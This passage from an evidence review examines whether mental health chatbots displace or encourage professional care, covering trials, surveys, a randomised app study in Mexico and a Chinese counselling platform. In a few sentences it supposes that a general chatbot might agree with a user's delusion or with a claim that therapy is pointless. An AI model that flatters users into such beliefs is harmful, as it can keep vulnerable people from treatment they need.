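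The trials were short. One was a single 20-minute session with Replika, and only three lasted longer than four weeks. Most participants were not patients. Two trials measured anxiety in students who used chatbots to practise spoken English. Three recruited people because of their mental health, two for symptoms of depression or anxiety and one for a high risk of an eating disorder.

The products' makers ran at least two of those three trials. Researchers at Dartmouth College built the therapy app Therabot and tested it on 210 people, and the company Limbic tested its app Limbic Care on 540. The results may still be right, but both teams had an interest in a good outcome, and independent teams have yet to repeat most of this work.

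Few of the 14 trials tested general chatbots. Three used ChatGPT, and in two of these the participants were surgical patients who received information about a knee replacement or an anaesthetic. The third tested ChatGPT alongside Gemini and Perplexity in 92 people in Pakistan. A fall in anxiety before an operation is weak evidence of how confiding in ChatGPT every night for a year affects someone with depression.

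### Chatbots as a route into care

Some chatbots are part of a health service, which makes them much less likely to displace it. NHS Talking Therapies, England's public service for anxiety and depression, lets people refer themselves, and some of its local services use a chatbot made by the company Limbic to take these referrals. In 2024 Johanna Habicht and other researchers, most of them Limbic employees, reported that referrals rose by 15% at services that adopted the chatbot and by 6% at similar services that did not. The comparison was not randomised, but it is some of the best evidence that a chatbot can bring people to professional care.

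Zhang and colleagues also reviewed Habicht and colleagues' observational study of 244 patients in the same service, some of whom used Limbic Care for exercises between therapy sessions. The patients who used it attended more of their therapy and had better results. The reviewers rated the study at serious risk of bias, and patients who choose to use an app may already be more motivated.

These results do not carry over easily to general chatbots. People who open Limbic's referral tool have already decided to contact a service, and the tool passes their details to the service's staff. If they described the same symptoms to ChatGPT, it would at most suggest that they see someone, and they would still have to find a therapist and make the appointment.

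### The objection from serious mental illness

The main objection to this case is that its evidence comes from people with milder problems, often using therapy apps, while the warnings concern people with psychosis or mania using general chatbots. Purohit and Heuer excluded anyone with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or a related diagnosis from their interviews, partly because such people may lose touch with reality. None of the 14 trials specifically recruited people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

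A chatbot helps when the obstacle to care is cost, shame or a waiting list. In psychosis, the obstacle is often that the person does not believe they are ill, and a chatbot that agrees with them makes this worse. Most people with serious mental illness in the United States receive some treatment, so many of them could lose care they already have.

Defenders can reply that 5.9 million American adults with serious mental illness had no treatment in 2025, and that a chatbot that recognised a delusion and urged the person to see a doctor might be the only source of that advice. Some of the newest models do this fairly well in simulated conversations, but nobody has shown that real patients take the advice. The objection is weaker for severe depression, because people who have it usually know that something is wrong and cost keeps many of them from treatment. The trials also found their clearest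 benefit in depression, although mostly in people with milder symptoms.

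## Whether chatbot use changes how often people see professionals

Most studies of whether chatbots displace professional care have either asked users whether their visits changed or compared users with non-users. A randomised trial in Mexico provides much stronger evidence, although it tested a therapy app rather than a general chatbot.

### What users report about their own visits

In October 2025, Ueda and colleagues surveyed 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 from a paid online panel. Of these, 638 used AI for mental health concerns on at least one day in a typical week, and 511 of those 638 had seen a mental health professional at some point. The researchers asked these 511 people whether they had seen professionals less often, more often or about as often since they began using AI for this purpose.

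| Weekly AI users who had ever seen a professional | People | Less often | About the same | More often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 511 | 28.4% | 57.3% | 14.3% |
| Currently seeing a professional | 172 | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
| Saw a professional only in the past | 339 | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
| Heavy AI users | 83 | 50.6% | 37.3% | 12.0% |
| Other AI users | 428 | 24.1% | 61.2% | 14.7% |

Overall, twice as many people reported seeing professionals less often as more often. This imbalance, which looks like displacement, comes entirely from former patients. Among current patients, more people had increased their visits than reduced them.

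This split would probably appear even if AI had no effect on anyone. People who stop therapy for any reason become former patients, so former patients will tend to report fewer visits. A woman who recovered, finished therapy in 2024 and began using ChatGPT that summer could truthfully answer "less often". Another woman, who left therapy years before she tried a chatbot, had no visits left to reduce, but she might give the same answer because she remembers going every week. Ueda and colleagues describe the answers as "perceived changes rather than observed behavioral shifts".

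Recovery could explain some of the decline. Of the 145 people who reported fewer visits, 82 scored below the cutoff for moderate to severe symptoms on the PHQ-4, a distress screener. The other 63, about 12% of everyone asked, are more worrying because they were still in considerable distress.

The researchers' published counts also allow a rough comparison with people who did not use AI every week. Among respondents who had ever seen a professional, 34% of weekly AI users were still seeing one, compared with 30% of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. If AI were causing many people to leave therapy, the share would probably be lower among weekly users, although their greater distress may have kept more of them in treatment.

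Half of the 83 heavy users reported fewer visits to professionals, but a sample this small has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. Losing care could also lead to heavy use, since someone who loses a therapist after a change of insurance may turn to ChatGPT. Heavy users rated AI about as highly as human professionals for general mental health concerns. They did not rate professionals lower than other respondents did, so there is little sign that chatbots had put them off therapists, although people can think well of therapists and still not see one.

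The sample was also unusual in that 70% of respondents had seen a mental health professional at some point, possibly because the invitation said the survey was about attitudes to seeking mental health help. The question about changed visits went only to people who had seen a professional, so it left out 127 weekly AI users who never had. Some of them might have made a first appointment if they had not had a chatbot.

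### Whether users are more likely than non-users to see professionals

In the same survey, 43% of current patients and 39% of former patients used AI weekly for mental health concerns, compared with 24% of people who had never seen a professional. After Ueda and colleagues adjusted for symptoms, suicidal thoughts, income and other characteristics, current patients still had 2.14 times the odds of weekly use compared with people who had never seen a professional (95% confidence interval 1.59 to 2.89), and former patients had 1.91 times the odds (1.48 to 2.46). Greater distress therefore probably doesn't fully explain the difference. McBain and colleagues found a similar link between chatbot use and recent talks with a physician among people aged 12 to 21, but did not adjust for symptoms.

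People who are comfortable discussing their troubles may be more willing to try both chatbots and therapy. The former patients who use AI could include some whom a chatbot drew away from therapy and others who turned to a chatbot after losing a therapist. These odds don't distinguish between the two groups, and neither does KFF's finding that 58% of users did not follow up with a professional.

### The randomised trial in Mexico

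Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, gave a therapy app to a random half of 1,964 women and compared the two groups' use of therapy. Because the assignment was random, the group without the app shows how much therapy the other group would probably have used without it, a comparison the surveys lack.

The researchers begin with a model of how someone chooses between an app and therapy. In the model, mental health depends on the use of both. Each takes resources such as money, time and energy, but therapy takes far more. A person goes to therapy if she values the improvement she expects from it more than the resources it takes.

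The table applies the model to two women, with invented values in pesos. The cost of a session includes the fee, the journey, the effort of arranging it and any embarrassment.

| Situation | Value of a session to her | Cost of a session | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First woman, no app | 600 | 500 | Goes to therapy |
| The app does part of the therapist's work | 450 | 500 | Stops going |
| Second woman, no app | 400 | 500 | Does not go |
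| The app helps her get more out of therapy | 550 | 500 | Starts going |
| The app makes her well enough to manage appointments | 400 | 350 | Starts going |
| The app helps her but changes neither figure | 400 | 500 | Still does not go |

The first woman stops therapy because the app (A) and therapy (T) are substitutes, so more of one reduces what the other adds to her mental health (H), and ∂²H/∂A∂T is negative. If they are complements, ∂²H/∂A∂T is positive and the app makes each session more useful, for example by helping her sleep and concentrate. The app can also draw people into therapy by making it easier to get. Someone with severe depression may find it exhausting to look for a therapist and travel across a city, so the researchers assume that therapy becomes easier to get as H rises. The woman in the last row has added access, and her use of therapy does not change.

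The app could displace therapy even if the two work independently. A woman who already feels better may care less about further improvement, so a session is worth less to her. In the model, the app can therefore increase therapy use, reduce it or leave it unchanged. The model suggests that reductions are most likely among people with mild distress, who may no longer need a therapist after using the app, and increases among people with moderate or severe distress.

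The researchers recruited women aged 18 to 50 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in April and May 2025. All had low or middle household incomes and scored at least 3 out of 12 on the PHQ-4. In the previous year, 31% had seen a therapist. The app, Mindsurf, combines a chatbot based on cognitive behavioural therapy with exercises, a mood diary and self-assessments. The comparison group received it after six months. At one, two and six months, the researchers asked everyone whether they had seen a psychologist, psychiatrist or therapist in the previous 30 days.

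| Time after the start | Comparison group | Increase with the app (percentage points) | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 15% | 3.2 | 0.1 to 6.3 |
| 2 months | 16% | 5.4 | 2.1 to 8.7 |
| 6 months | 15% | 7.6 | 4.1 to 11.1 |
| All three surveys | 15% | 5.2 | 3.2 to 7.2 |

Overall, the app raised the share of women who had seen a professional for therapy in the previous month by 35%, from about 150 in every 1,000 without the app to about 202 with it. At six months, women with the app also attended 0.29 more sessions a month than the comparison group, which averaged 0.51. The effect seems to have grown over time, but the difference between the first month and the sixth could be due to chance.

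The increase was largest among women with severe distress on the PHQ-4, at 8.4 percentage points, compared with 6.5 among those with moderate distress and 1.9 among those with mild distress. The last figure is not statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from about −1.0 to 4.8, so a large fall in therapy is unlikely even in the group where the model most strongly predicts displacement.

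These figures are averages, so some women could have replaced therapy with the app even though attendance rose overall. If the app led 82 women in every 1,000 to start therapy and 30 to stop, the net increase would still be 52. Attendance rose by about 4 percentage points among women who had been in therapy during the previous year and by 5.7 points among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The app apparently did not cause many recent patients to drop out.

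The reason attendance rose is less clear. Only four women contacted a therapist through the app's referral service. The women's own views of mental illness did not change, and their opinion of their neighbours' views improved only slightly. Angelucci and colleagues favour the explanation that milder symptoms made therapy more useful or easier to start. This does not fit easily with the results for women with severe distress. Their depression improved only about half as much as that of women with moderate distress, who improved most, but their therapy attendance rose at least as much. A small improvement might matter more to someone who is very unwell. The app's self-assessments may also have shown some women that they needed help.

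The women's mental health improved by 0.29 standard deviations overall, close to the average in the meta-analysis of chatbot trials. The extra therapy accounted for at most 5% of that improvement, so the app helped mainly through its direct effect. The women who felt better did not give up on professional care.

### How far the Mexican result applies to ChatGPT

Mindsurf has safeguards that general chatbots may lack. Its maker restricts it to mental health topics, tests it with messages about risk, and has mental health professionals review a sample of conversations. A separate AI system looks for signs of acute distress so that staff can follow up. ChatGPT might have a different effect on how often people see professionals, particularly if it agrees with a user who says therapy is pointless.

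The women also used Mindsurf for an average of only about four hours over six months, and just 10% were still using it by the last week. Someone who talks to ChatGPT for an hour a day, four days a week, would reach that total in a week. Light use of an app is unlikely to replace a therapist, so the trial is weak evidence about the heavy users in the survey by Ueda and colleagues. Women in the comparison group could also use ChatGPT, so the trial measured the effect of adding Mindsurf to whatever support was already available.

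"Severe distress" in this trial means a score of 9 or more on the PHQ-4, and the researchers did not study women with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder separately. Feeling better may help an anxious woman make an appointment, but it is less likely to lead someone with psychosis to make one if she does not believe she is ill. The trial therefore does not resolve the concern raised by the Danish records study, whose patients were all in psychiatric care.

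The women reported their own visits, and those who had received a free mental health app may have felt they should report taking care of themselves. The researchers found little sign of this bias. In one check, they told a random subset of participants the study's main hypothesis, and the effects did not grow. About 18% of the women did not answer the six-month survey, but the increase in therapy was similar among those who completed all three surveys. The researchers declared no financial or other conflicts of interest, unlike the company teams behind some earlier trials.

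A wider rollout of the app might increase the use of therapy less than the trial did. Mexico has about one psychiatrist per 100,000 people, and if millions of women wanted appointments at once, many would have to wait. The 983 women who received the app in the trial were too few to cause such delays.

### When an online counselling community added AI

Zhang, Zheng and Yan (2026), in *Generative AI and Two-Tiered Online Mental Health Communities*, used records from a large Chinese counselling platform to study what people did after it introduced an AI chatbot. Patients on the platform can post questions for free and pay counsellors for private sessions. The chatbot, added in February 2023, replied to posts in Thoughts, one of the two sections of the free forum, but not in Answers, the other section. Licensed counsellors replied in both.

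The researchers compared posting in 2023 with the same weeks of 2022. After the launch, patients' posts in Thoughts roughly doubled relative to the level expected from 2022, while posts in Answers fell by about 64%. The researchers' estimates imply about 420 more posts a week in Thoughts and 440 fewer in Answers. Most of the growth in Thoughts could therefore have come from people moving there from Answers, with few additional people asking for help.

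This is good evidence that people will move to where they get a quick reply. It is weaker evidence that chatbots displace professionals, because human counsellors also replied in Thoughts, so a patient who moved there could still hear from one. Counsellors' replies in that section rose slightly after the chatbot arrived. But counsellors who had previously answered questions without earning anything from private sessions replied less often. The researchers think this was partly because the chatbot's replies drew attention away from theirs, since counsellors' posts received fewer likes after the launch. AI could therefore reduce free professional help even if patients still want it.

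The records of paid sessions come closer to measuring professional care. Counsellors who posted in the free forum after the launch gained new paying clients, and those who did not post lost some. The researchers interpret this as competition for patients' attention, and conclude that AI and counsellors can complement each other. However, the counsellors who did not post outnumbered those who did by more than six to one. Averaged over all the counsellors, the estimates imply a small fall in new clients, which does not fit well with that conclusion.

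Counsellors chose whether to post, so those who gained clients may have been more ambitious or had more free time. The comparison between years could also reflect other changes in China, which ended its zero-Covid policy shortly before the chatbot arrived. The records cover only the platform, so a patient who stopped paying for sessions there might have found a therapist elsewhere, recovered, or gone without care.

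### Whether warnings can send people to professionals

If a chatbot draws people away from professional care, a clear message about its limits might lead some of them back. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, tested this idea with 768 college students. Each student read about an imaginary university chatbot that offered reassurance and coping advice. The researchers randomly varied whether the description included a promise to protect personal data and a warning that the chatbot could not replace professional care. They then measured, on scales from 1 to 5, the students' intention to seek professional help and their risk of relying too much on the chatbot.

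| Messages in the description | Intention to seek professional help | Risk of overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.34 | 3.10 |
| Privacy promise only | 3.39 | 3.03 |
| Warning only | 3.77 | 2.66 |
| Both | 3.96 | 2.42 |

The warning on its own raised students' intention to seek help by 0.43 points, a moderate effect given how much their answers varied. The students were also slightly more willing to use the chatbot as a supplementary source of support, perhaps because disclosing a chatbot's limits makes it seem more trustworthy.

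The students' stated intentions are a poor substitute for data on actual visits. The warning told students to contact a professional if their distress became severe, and the questions then asked whether they would do so. Some students may have repeated the advice they had just read. They were also only imagining distress. In a real crisis, a safety message can feel like a rejection, as some interviewees in the review by Kahlon and colleagues found.

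The researchers suggest testing warnings in working chatbots and counting how many people click through to sources of help or use a referral. Clicks alone could mislead. In the Mexican trial, attendance at therapy rose by about 5 percentage points, but almost none of the women used the app's referral service, so counting referrals would have missed nearly all of the increase.
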